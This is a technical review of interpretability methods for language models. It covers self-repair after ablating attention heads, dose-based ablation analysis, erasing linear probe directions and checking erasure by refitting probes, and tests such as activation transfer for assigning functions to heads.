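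Suppose the right token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so normalization restores almost 0.2 of the lost 0.5 without any other component changing its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider the figure rough.

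Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that erase what earlier components wrote. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons can erase a lot. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most responsive neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved changed with the text, and Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

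Head 10.7, one of the negative name movers, works in a similar way. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that this head lowers the score of a token if earlier layers already predict it and it appears earlier in the text. Removing a name mover leaves the head with less to suppress. They estimate that this explains 39% of self-repair in a narrow task.

### The value that replaces a head's output

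The damage also depends on what researchers substitute for the head's output. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, averaging over sentences with three unrelated names. The original sentences all repeat a name, so averaging over them would have preserved that information.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage: deletion, which shows what the head contributed, and spoofing, which does not. If we replace a name mover's output with its output on a sentence about Peter, the model loses the information that the answer is "Mary" (deletion) and receives false information that it is "Peter" (spoofing).

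To reduce spoofing, they search for the one constant that does the least damage. If $M(x)$ is the model's normal output on input $x$, $M(x, a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them, the optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M(x,a),\, M(x))\big]$$

The constant is the same for every input, so it contains no information about any particular one. No other replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average. The average damage from a random replacement is an average over its possible values, so it can't be lower than the damage from the least harmful value. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation therefore comes from the replacement and not from the lost information.

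Most of the damage on the indirect-object task was of this kind. For the median head or MLP in GPT-2 Small, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most heads are not in the proposed circuit, so the median component may matter little to the task, and these percentages could be different for the name mover heads.

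Optimal ablation doesn't prevent self-repair. Later layers still respond to the constant, and the search may select a constant that leads them to compensate well. A small effect under optimal ablation therefore doesn't prove that the component contributes little in the intact model.

### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that the apparent reaction to ablation is a fixed relationship that exists before any ablation. Earlier studies compared a component's normal and ablated states. Those two points can't show whether another component switches on at some threshold or responds in proportion to the disturbance throughout, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the disturbance's size.

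Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters classified statements as true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris or in Rome. In each model, one or two neurons, called the "core", carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

Let $m$ be the midpoint between a core neuron's activations on the two statements, and let $\Delta$ be its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the original. Replacing the activation with any value $v$ then corresponds to a dose:

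$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Suppose the activation is 6 on the original statement and 4 on its partner. Then $m$ = 5 and $\Delta$ = −2.

| Replacement value | Calculation | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (no change) | 2(5 − 6)/(−2) | +1 |
| 5 (midpoint) | 2(5 − 5)/(−2) | 0 |
| 4 (partner's activation) | 2(5 − 4)/(−2) | −1 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | 2(5 − 0)/(−2) | −5 |

The midpoint removes the information that distinguishes the two statements. The natural range for this pair runs from −1 to +1, so zero ablation lands far outside it and gives later layers an exaggerated version of the opposite signal. For the partner statement, $\Delta$ is +2 and zero ablation lands at +5, which exaggerates that statement's own signal. Zero ablation therefore pushes the first statement's verdict in the wrong direction and its partner's in the right direction.

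Mean ablation can have the same problem. If the average activation over the dataset is 5.5, the dose for this pair is +0.5. For a pair with activations of 5.1 and 4.9, the same average gives a dose of +5 because the two activations are so close. In resample ablation, substituting a value from a statement of the same kind gives a dose near +1 and hardly changes anything, while a value from the opposite kind gives a dose near −1.

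### How later units respond to the dose

To measure what a later neuron, or other unit $r$, contributes at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues replaced its activation with the one it has on the partner statement and recorded how far the margin for the correct verdict fell. They applied the corresponding dose to the core on the partner statement too. Within the natural range, they found that the contribution is roughly a straight line:

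$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what the unit contributes using information from outside the core, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core's signal. For example, if $\mathrm{own}_r$ is 0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −1.5, the contribution is −1.0 in the intact model, 0.5 at the midpoint and 2.0 when the core has its partner's activation.

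The unit opposes the core at both the first and last of these values. At a dose of −1 the core favours the wrong verdict, so opposing it supports the correct one. Someone who measured only those two values would see a unit that opposes the correct verdict until the core fails and then supports it. Ahmad and colleagues call units with a negative slope counterweights and those with a positive slope relays.

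They used the models' weights to choose candidate units whose outputs strongly promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". Of the 81 candidates the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. They fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65–91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model. Normalization accounted for at most 4.5% of the responses they checked.

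The 68 units have a nonzero slope, which is a weaker condition than a straight-line response. The held-out doses are better evidence for a straight line, and they also count against a sharp threshold. But they lie between the fitted doses, so a gently curved response could also have passed. The ratio of counterweights to relays may reflect how Ahmad and colleagues chose the candidates. Responses level off beyond −1, so the line can't predict the response at the example's dose of −5.

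Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten of the circuit's other heads are in later layers, where the core can influence them.

| Head | Role in the circuit | Slope | Follows the linear account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
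| 11.6 | Backup | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No, curved |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No, nearly flat |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No, nearly flat |

The seven heads that follow the account, including the third name mover, are all counterweights. Head 11.10 responds largely through head 10.7, and its curve became almost straight when the researchers controlled both head 10.7 and the core. The count of seven depends on the choice of reference value. With a different value, all ten heads passed, but the predictions at new doses were less accurate.

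The evidence covers two narrow tasks, each with one answer position. Ahmad and colleagues also say they can't rule out that some components do nothing in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

### Do other parts switch on, or does a standing opposition end?

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the backup heads in GPT-2 Small contribute more when the name movers are removed. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backup heads at their normal outputs during the removal lowered the margin by a further 0.57, so their response does protect the answer.

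They also devised a way to find backup heads. They ablated every other head twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and ranked the heads by how much the effect of ablation grew when the name movers were missing. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, the figure fell to about 40%, below the 50% expected by chance, so the response is specific to losing the name movers rather than a general reaction to damage. The response also persisted when they kept normalization fixed.

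The backup heads already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, so none of this shows that they were dormant. Their contribution also grew as the researchers removed more name movers, as we would expect from a fixed negative slope.

Suppose a head adds 3 to the right answer's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 1. Another component could explain the difference in at least three ways. It could be a suppressor that cancels two-thirds of whatever the head adds, a backup that gradually adds more as the head's signal weakens, or a backup that starts only when the signal falls below half strength.

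| Head's signal | With a suppressor | With a gradual backup | With a threshold backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| Half | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 | 1.5 + 0 = 1.5 |
| None | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

Complete removal raises the loss by 1 in every column. Freezing the other component at its normal output during the removal makes the increase 3 in every column, so the freezing test can't distinguish the cases either. Halving the signal raises the loss by 0.5 with a suppressor or a gradual backup, but by 1.5 with a threshold backup. Varying how much of the signal is removed can therefore reveal a threshold, and the results of Ahmad and colleagues are evidence against one for most of the units they tested.

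But varying the dose can't distinguish a suppressor from a gradual backup, because both have a negative slope. We also need to know what the component does in the intact model. Head 10.7 lowers the right name's score there, so it responds to the ablation by opposing that name less. The backup heads together raise the right name's score even before the ablation. Their negative slopes show that the name movers' signal keeps their contribution low, not that they work against the answer. "Gradual backup" therefore describes them better than "switching on" or "released opposition".

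Rushing and Nanda give further evidence that the backup heads can move names but normally do so less. These heads sometimes move names in ordinary text, and they start doing so on the indirect-object task when researchers give them the residual stream that the name movers normally receive.

The linear account may not explain the backup heads' whole response. The slopes of the five backup heads that follow it add up to about 0.31, so cancelling the core's signal should raise their contribution by about 0.31 logits. Gong and colleagues measured a rise of 1.11, but they removed three name movers instead of two and measured contributions differently, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

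### How much each mechanism restores

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (November 2026) divided the repair on the indirect-object task into its sources. They zeroed the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to retrieving the right name, and the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. The known suppression heads accounted for 0.32 of this by subtracting less, and normalization for about 0.14. The remaining 0.51 is the net change in all other heads and MLPs. It isn't all new support, because it also includes any MLP that erases less after the ablation.

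The researchers also tested six Pythia models after removing heads with similar direct effects. In the table, the output loss is the fall in the correct name's margin, so a negative value means the margin grew. The last two columns show the loss when they held selected heads at their normal outputs.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Output loss | Output loss, backups held | Output loss, backups and suppressors held |
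|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | −0.125 | 0.815 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 0.354 | 0.464 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 0.675 | 0.905 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

In the two smallest models, most of the difference comes from holding the suppression heads fixed as well. The backup heads have the larger effect in the 1.4B, 2.8B and 12B models, while the suppression heads do in the 6.9B model. Neither mechanism has the larger effect at every size, so a finding about one model's self-repair may not apply to another, even in the same family.

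The retrieval heads also seem to affect backup heads and suppression heads by different routes. When Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input of selected later heads, the backup heads' contribution hardly changed or fell slightly, while the suppression heads' contribution rose. This suggests that the retrieval heads affect the backup heads mainly through other components, so tracing only direct connections could miss the backup heads.

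### Judging a head by its removal

In the made-up example, removing the head lowers the final logit by 1 whichever mechanism is at work. This drop correctly measures how much worse the model does without the head, but not always how much the head contributes in normal use. With a suppressor, the head adds 3 but its presence raises the final logit by only 1, so ablation gives the right net contribution and the direct effect overstates it. With either kind of backup, the head contributes the full 3 in the intact model, so ablation measures only a third of its contribution.

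With a threshold backup, partial damage can also do more harm than complete removal, because halving the signal reduces performance by 1.5. A researcher who tested only complete removal would then underestimate how sensitive the model is to errors in that head.

The effect of changing one component also depends on the others, as Kadem and Zheng warned. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) shows that activation patching can miss or exaggerate the effects of heads in the indirect-object circuit that matter only under certain conditions.

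Comparisons between models have the same weakness. In the Pythia tests, the removed heads directly contributed about 0.8 logits in both the 410M and 12B models. If we judged them only by how their removal changed the output, they would seem slightly harmful in the smaller model and clearly useful in the larger one.

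## Erasing what a probe reads, then checking whether it is gone

Ablating a head removes everything that head writes. Researchers often use a narrower intervention to test whether a model uses one piece of information, such as the number of open brackets at some point in a text. They train a linear probe to predict that number from the residual stream, delete the direction the probe uses, and continue the forward pass. They conclude that the model needed the information if task accuracy falls sharply, and that it didn't if accuracy hardly changes.

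If $h$ is the stream and $\hat w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the deletion is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w$$

For $h$ = (2, 1) and $\hat w$ = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 2, and subtracting $2\hat w$ leaves (0.8, −0.6). The probe's output is now 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, and the same procedure gives zero for any other stream. Both conclusions assume that this removes the information, but it may remove only the form that this probe reads.

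### Two earlier controls

A probe can also score well without revealing much about the model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and trained probes to predict the tags from the activations of ELMo, a recurrent language model. They reasoned that ELMo can't have learned random tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high score on real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind this control task. The activations identify the word, and the word determines its random tag, so a probe can get part of the answer from the model.

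Control tasks don't test whether the model uses the property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced a method for this, *Amnesic Probing*. They erased a property from the activations of BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, and measured how well it still predicted words. A probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but erasing this property from the last layer left BERT's word-prediction accuracy at 94%. Erasing whether a word names a person, place or other entity lowered it from 94% to 83%, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to 93%.

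They also gave the erased labels back to the model and fine-tuned its output stage. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the drop. Accuracy recovered fully for entity names but only to 74% for grammatical relations, where the erasure had removed up to 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions.

### Refitting the probe

Deleting a single direction remains common, and in *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) checked whether it removes the information. The main experiments use small four-layer models trained on artificial tasks where the correct value at every position is known. In the parity task, the model reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports at each position whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In the bracket task, it reports how many brackets are open. Some of the models are transformers, and others are recurrent models such as Mamba, which carries a running state from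 one token to the next.

After each deletion, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations. For bracket depth in the transformer's first layer, accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the deletion. For parity in Mamba's last layer, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of 60 trained models, the new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy. On the bracket task, the same deletion reduced the transformer's task accuracy by about a third, even though the depth was still perfectly readable.

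Jiang explains this with an example in which a value is stored twice. Let $y$ be +1 or −1 and let the stream be $h = (y, y)$. If the probe uses the first coordinate, deleting that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ from the second.

| Coordinate that later layers use | Task accuracy after the deletion | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| First | Collapses | Perfect |
| Second | Unchanged | Perfect |

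The stream contains $y$ in both cases, so the drop in accuracy shows only which copy the later layers use. If the drop is small, the model may still be using the other copy of $y$. A large drop shows that the model depends on one coordinate, but not what would happen if $y$ were missing from the stream.

Deleting a probe's direction can also have little effect because the stream hardly varies along it. Jiang trains probes on activations rescaled to equal variance, and converting a direction back to the original scale gives extra weight to coordinates that barely change. In a pretrained Mamba model, the parity direction had no more variance than a random one, so we could not have learned much by deleting it.

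### Erasing a whole subspace

To remove the remaining copies, Jiang used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method that Elazar and colleagues had applied to BERT. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Null It Out* as a way to remove attributes such as gender from word vectors. As a test of necessity, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
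2. Delete its direction from all the activations.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and delete its direction too. Repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing, or until the number of deletions reaches a limit.
4. Delete all the collected directions at once in the running model and measure task accuracy.
5. Repeat step 4 with the same number of random directions.

Each new probe works with activations that no longer contain the earlier directions, so the collected directions are at right angles to one another. The combined deletion is therefore

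$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (h \cdot \hat w_i)\,\hat w_i$$

For $h = (y, y)$, the first round can delete the first coordinate and the second round can delete the second. After that, no probe can find $y$. Step 5 serves the same purpose as removing an equal number of random components in an ablation test.

Jiang applied the test to two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after fine-tuning each on the two tasks. The relative loss is the drop in accuracy divided by the gap between the model's original accuracy and guessing. If accuracy falls from 98% to 64% on a task where guessing gets 50%, the relative loss is 34/48, or 0.71. The table gives averages over four fine-tuning runs, with up to 256 of the stream's 768 dimensions deleted.

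| Task | Model | New probe's accuracy after erasure | Relative loss | Relative loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Pythia-160M | 54% | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity | Mamba-130M | 64% | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Bracket depth | Pythia-160M | 42% | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Bracket depth | Mamba-130M | 49% | 0.71 | 0.10 |

The conclusion reverses on parity. Deleting one direction at the most readable layer had caused a relative loss of 0.036 in Pythia and 0.0002 in Mamba, which would suggest that neither model used what the probe found. The bracket results are less clear, especially for Pythia, because random deletions also did damage.

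The erasure was usually incomplete. The new probe fell to chance accuracy (50% on parity and about 9% on bracket depth) before the limit in only 4 of the 16 runs. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity.

### How much the larger losses show

The reversal makes the parity losses look more surprising than they are. Jiang erased parity from one of the last three layers of Pythia or the last two of Mamba. After the last layer only the readout remains, and apart from its normalization it is normally a linear map, much like a probe. If no linear probe can read parity there, the readout probably can't either. The result is good evidence that the single-direction test gave a false negative, but we learn little from it about how the model computes parity.

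The bracket result in the four-layer transformer is more informative because Jiang erased depth after the first layer, leaving three layers that could have recomputed it. Deleting 32 of the 128 dimensions caused a relative loss of 0.83, compared with 0.04 for deleting random directions.

One four-layer Mamba model gave the opposite result on parity. After Jiang deleted 23 directions from its last layer, a new probe scored 51.4%, but the model still solved the task. The normalization isn't linear, so it may have made parity readable again, or the probe may have missed something.

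INLP may also delete much more than the property. In the example of the value stored twice, one deletion is enough if we choose the direction from the average stream for $y = -1$ to the average for $y = +1$. That direction is $(1, 1)/\sqrt 2$, and deleting it from $(y, y)$ leaves $(0, 0)$. This method is called mean projection. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that it hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less.

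*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of the BERT experiment with both methods. The table shows BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.1% before any deletion.

| Property | Method | Directions | Accuracy, property erased | Accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
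| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed part of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad part of speech | INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |

With INLP, random deletions did more damage than erasing the property for two of the three properties, so those tests give no evidence that BERT uses those two properties. With mean projection, erasing the property did more damage than random deletions in all three cases. LEACE, a related method that provably removes all linear information about a property from the data used to fit it, gave similar results.

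Parity has only two values, so mean projection would need to remove only one direction, while INLP removed an average of 140 from Pythia and 255 from Mamba. The random control accounts for the number of directions removed, but not for other useful information those directions may contain. Repeating the test with mean projection or LEACE would show how much of the 0.71 and 0.89 comes from losing parity alone.

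An intervention can also change a property instead of removing it, for example by making BERT's activations encode a plural subject where the sentence has a singular one. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) used separately trained probes to measure how completely an intervention changed its target and how little it changed another property. They found a trade-off between the two. Methods that changed the property were more reliable than INLP and another removal method at every layer, but no method was reliable across all layers.

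### Why the most readable layer may not be the most damaging

Jiang also deleted the probe's direction at each layer of the pretrained models, one layer at a time. On the bracket task, the deletion never caused the largest relative loss at the layer where the probe did best.

| Model | Layers | Most readable layer | Loss there | Most damaging layer | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 11 | 0.19 | 7 | 0.30 |
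| Pythia-410M | 24 | 22 | 0.04 | 9 | 0.21 |
| Mamba-130M | 24 | 23 | 0.01 | 19 | 0.46 |

A probe measures whether a layer's activations contain the depth in linear form, while the deletion measures how much later computation depends on one direction. Once a layer has written the depth to the residual stream, the depth can stay readable through to the output, and later layers can add more copies. Deleting the direction at the last layer affects only the output stage, which may use another copy. Deleting it at layer 7 of Pythia-160M also changes the input to the four remaining layers.

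Early deletions can also do less damage, because later layers have more opportunity to recompute the value. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. When they erased it from one of the remaining layers, later probes lost 17 to 46 points. Together, these effects could make deletions in the middle layers the most damaging, though Jiang's experiment doesn't test this explanation.

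The exact layers are approximate. Pythia-160M's probe is near its maximum from layer 6 onward, so tiny differences decide which layer counts as most readable. The largest losses also vary greatly between runs (0.30 ± 0.19 in that model). On parity, Pythia-160M's most readable layer is also the one where deletion does the most damage. Because Jiang deleted only one direction at a time, the losses show where the model is fragile rather than where it depends on the information.

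### Frozen probes after a layer is removed

Refitting also matters when researchers remove part of a layer and use a probe to see what was lost. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the 12-layer model TabPFNv2 to predict the class of each row in a table. The layer 9 probe was right 78.0% of the time. They then froze that probe and removed the MLP from one layer at a time. Accuracy fell to 40.4% without the layer 0 MLP and to 45.1% without the layer 9 MLP. They concluded that layer 0 sets up a coordinate system for later layers and that layer 9 puts the class information into a readable form.

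When a frozen probe fails, the failure doesn't show whether the information was lost or only changed format. Suppose the intact stream is $(y, 0)$ and the probe reads the first coordinate. Removing a layer could change the stream to $(0, y)$, which keeps all the information, or to $(0, 0)$, which keeps none. The frozen probe fails in both cases, while a refitted probe fails only in the second.

Biloš and colleagues also refitted their probes after removing an MLP. On 11 datasets, where the intact probe averaged 90.7%, the refitted probe scored 6.3 points lower without layer 9's MLP and 48.1 points lower without layer 0's. For layer 9, the frozen probe had therefore failed mostly because the format changed.

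For layer 0, the paper argues that the class information survives in a form the rest of the network can't use. The results give little support for this. Averaged over all 49 datasets, the refitted probe lost about 40 points, leaving its accuracy near 38%, below the 50% that comes from always guessing the most common class. Information may have survived in a nonlinear form, but a linear probe can't show that.

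A second model, TabICLv2, gives a cleaner comparison. Its first layers process each column of the table, and the third combines a row's columns into one vector. The probes below use the activations entering the model's main stack of 12 layers.

| Layer removed | Model's accuracy | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| First column layer | 83.6% | 58.3% | 78.7% |
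| Third column layer | 58.3% | 55.5% | 75.2% |

The frozen probe gives almost the same result for both removals, although one lowered the model's performance by 2.8 points and the other by 28.1. The refitted probe shows that most of the class information survived in both cases. Later layers have fixed weights, like a frozen probe, but they still worked well after the first change of format and not after the second. We can see this only by comparing all three measurements.

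### Limits of the refitting check

Information can remain in a vector after a linear probe fails to detect it. Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to reduce a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network trained on the same erased vectors still reached 85.0%. The MLPs in a transformer are also nonlinear, so a model that still works after linear erasure may be using a form of the property that the linear probe can't detect.

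The result can depend on how researchers fit the linear probe. *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure* (2026) reports that, after LEACE erased a property from an image network's features, a probe trained by gradient descent got about 51% accuracy, close to chance. A probe fitted with an exact formula reached 83–96% when both the erasure and the probe used low-precision arithmetic. The difference came from rounding errors and disappeared at higher precision. Even a high-precision erasure left 58.5–59.8% accuracy on new data, so testing only on the data used for the erasure can make the erasure look more complete than it is.

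Jiang ran the deletion tests only on small models, the largest with 410 million parameters, and only on artificial tasks. In these tasks, the probed property is also the answer the model has to give, so a model that solves the task must encode the property by the time it produces its output. A language model predicting ordinary text doesn't have to encode parts of speech or any other property a researcher chooses.

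Researchers also need a labeled property before they can train a probe, even when they use decodability as one of several tests of an attention head. The label may not distinguish different computations. For example, bracket depth is always the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, so one model could track which brackets are open while another only counts. A probe for depth could succeed on both models, and erasing depth could harm both.

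## Attention heads that pass three tests of function and fail a fourth

Researchers usually assign a function to an attention head on more evidence than a probe. They may also show that removing the head harms a behaviour and that restoring its output repairs the damage. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined heads that passed all three tests and added a fourth, which copies a head's output into a prompt that requires a different computation. None of the tested heads clearly passed it. How much this weakens the case for their assigned functions depends on what we expect a head's output to carry.

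### The four tests

Quirke used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral) and five families of short questions, about arithmetic, comparing numbers, dates, clock times, and properties of numbers such as being odd or prime. A sixth family, of factual questions, was the control. Each family had 25 questions.

| Test | Procedure | A head passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Selective necessity | Set the head's output to zero at every token | One family suffers clearly more than the others |
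| Decodability | Train a probe on the head's output | The probe can tell which family or operation the prompt involves |
| Repair | Remove the head, then restore its original output at some positions | Most of the damage disappears |
| Transfer | Copy the head's output from a prompt that asks for one operation into a prompt that asks for another | The answer changes to fit the copied operation, and control patches don't have the same effect |

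The selectivity score for a head or set of heads $h$ is

$$s_h = \Delta_{\text{target}}(h) - \max_{f \neq \text{target}} \Delta_f(h)$$

where $\Delta_f(h)$ is the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer on family $f$ when $h$ is removed. In Qwen, removing a set of five heads cost 1.875 nats on time questions and at most 0.486 nats on any other family, so the score is 1.389. A loss of 1.875 nats cuts a probability to about 15% of its former value.

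Quirke selected five heads for each of the 18 combinations of three models and six families. Thirteen combinations passed cleanly. Two of those involve the factual control, so 11 of the 15 combinations for the computation families passed. The border between passing and failing is loose. Llama's date heads count as clean although their effect on another family was 0.721 nats, compared with 1.206 on dates. Mistral's digit heads count as having broader effects, with 0.240 nats on another family and 0.543 on digits.

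Whether Qwen's five arithmetic heads appear selective also depends on the measure. Removing them lowers log-probability by 0.364 nats on arithmetic and by at most 0.051 elsewhere, so they are selective by that measure. But when Quirke let the model write its answers, removing them spoiled 10.0% of arithmetic answers and 17.5% of answers in another family.

This screening method comes from Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. They found five heads in Qwen2.5-7B whose removal lowered accuracy by 60.5 points on grade-school math problems but by only 1.0 point on general benchmarks. They also found "universal heads", mostly in the first two layers, that matter for many tasks. One of these, head 3 in layer 0 of the same model, is among the five heads that Quirke selected for dates, and that set of five failed the selectivity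 test.

The repair test is weaker evidence than it may seem. Restoring a head's output at every position undoes the removal, so some restoration always works. The test shows where in the text the model depends on the head.

### The time-arithmetic head

The highest-ranked of Qwen's five time heads is head 0 in layer 0. When Quirke removed it, restoring its output in the second half of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer positions repaired only 6%. For all five heads together, restoring the outputs across the whole prompt repaired 72%, and restoring them at the answer positions repaired 48%. These two shares add up to more than 100%, so the two restorations repair some of the same damage.

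Quirke then copied the head's output from prompts that add hours into prompts that subtract them. If the output carries an instruction to add, the source prompt's answer should become more likely. It did, by 1.209 nats, which more than triples its probability. But the source's answer gained even more, 1.338 nats, when both prompts asked for the same operation, so that there was no change of operation to transfer. Candidates that no operation would produce also became more likely. The set of five heads showed the same pattern, with a gain of 1.328 nats when the operations differed and 1.600 when they matched.

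Quirke concludes that the patch moved broad context from the source prompt rather than information about addition. This is the simplest reading, but the comparison doesn't rule out that the head carries some information about the operation. The two averages come from different pairs of prompts, and the source's answer may have had more room to rise in one set than in the other. Quirke also gives no margins of error for the averages.

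### What each control rules out

To illustrate the controls, suppose the source prompt asks for the largest of 2, 5, 7 and 9, and the target prompt asks for the smallest. After the patch, the model's score for 9 rises relative to its score for 2. The head may have carried the instruction "choose the largest", but there are other explanations.

| Control | What goes into the target prompt | Conclusion if the effect is just as large |
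|---|---|---|
| Same computation | Output from another prompt that asks for the smallest number | The effect comes from other features of the source prompt |
| Same answer | Output from a prompt with the answer 9 but a different question, such as which number is closest to 10 | The patch moves the answer, not the operation |
| Random | A random vector of the same length | Any disturbance of this size would have the effect |
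| Same prompt | The target's own output | The patching procedure itself disturbs the model |

The same-answer control is necessary here because the two prompts list the same numbers, so a transferred operation and a copied answer would both produce 9. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025) avoids this problem by using different numbers. It describes patching from a problem that requires 5 + 3 into one that requires 11 − 7. The model should answer 18 if the patch carries addition and 8 if it carries the answer.

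Quirke ran the full transfer test in about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation family. These are the single heads whose damage was mostly repaired at prompt positions:

| Model and family | Head | Damage repaired | Change in the source's answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 0.0 | 82% | +1.209 |
| Llama, digits | 0.5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | 8.11 | 95% | −0.210 |
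| Llama, comparison | 6.4 | 104% | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparison | 8.1 | 95% | +0.126 |

The Mistral comparison head failed in the same way as the time head. The source's answer gained 0.236 nats on the correct one, but it gained more, 0.279 nats, in the same-computation control. Llama's five digit heads came closer to passing. Copying their outputs raised the source's answer by 0.160 nats, while the control had almost no effect. Quirke counts this as a failure because only 1.3% of answers changed. That is reasonable if the claim is that the heads select the operation, but they may still contribute slightly to the choice.

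### What the probes could read

The heads with almost no transfer effect may write nearly the same output whichever operation the prompt requires. Zeroing such a constant output can do damage even though it carries no information about the operation, and restoring it repairs the damage. But copying it from one date question to another changes nothing.

The probe results fit this explanation for Mistral's date head. A probe using that head alone could tell "before" from "after" only 56% of the time, where guessing gets about 50%. For Mistral's comparison head, the probe identified which of five relations the prompt asked for only 4% of the time. When the probe used these heads together with the others in their sets, it identified the family of the question with accuracies of 93% and 91%. The heads therefore passed the decodability test for the kind of question but not for the operation that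 Quirke tried to transfer, so the failed transfer is unsurprising. Even the result for families isn't specific to these heads, because random heads from the same layers separated the families at least as well.

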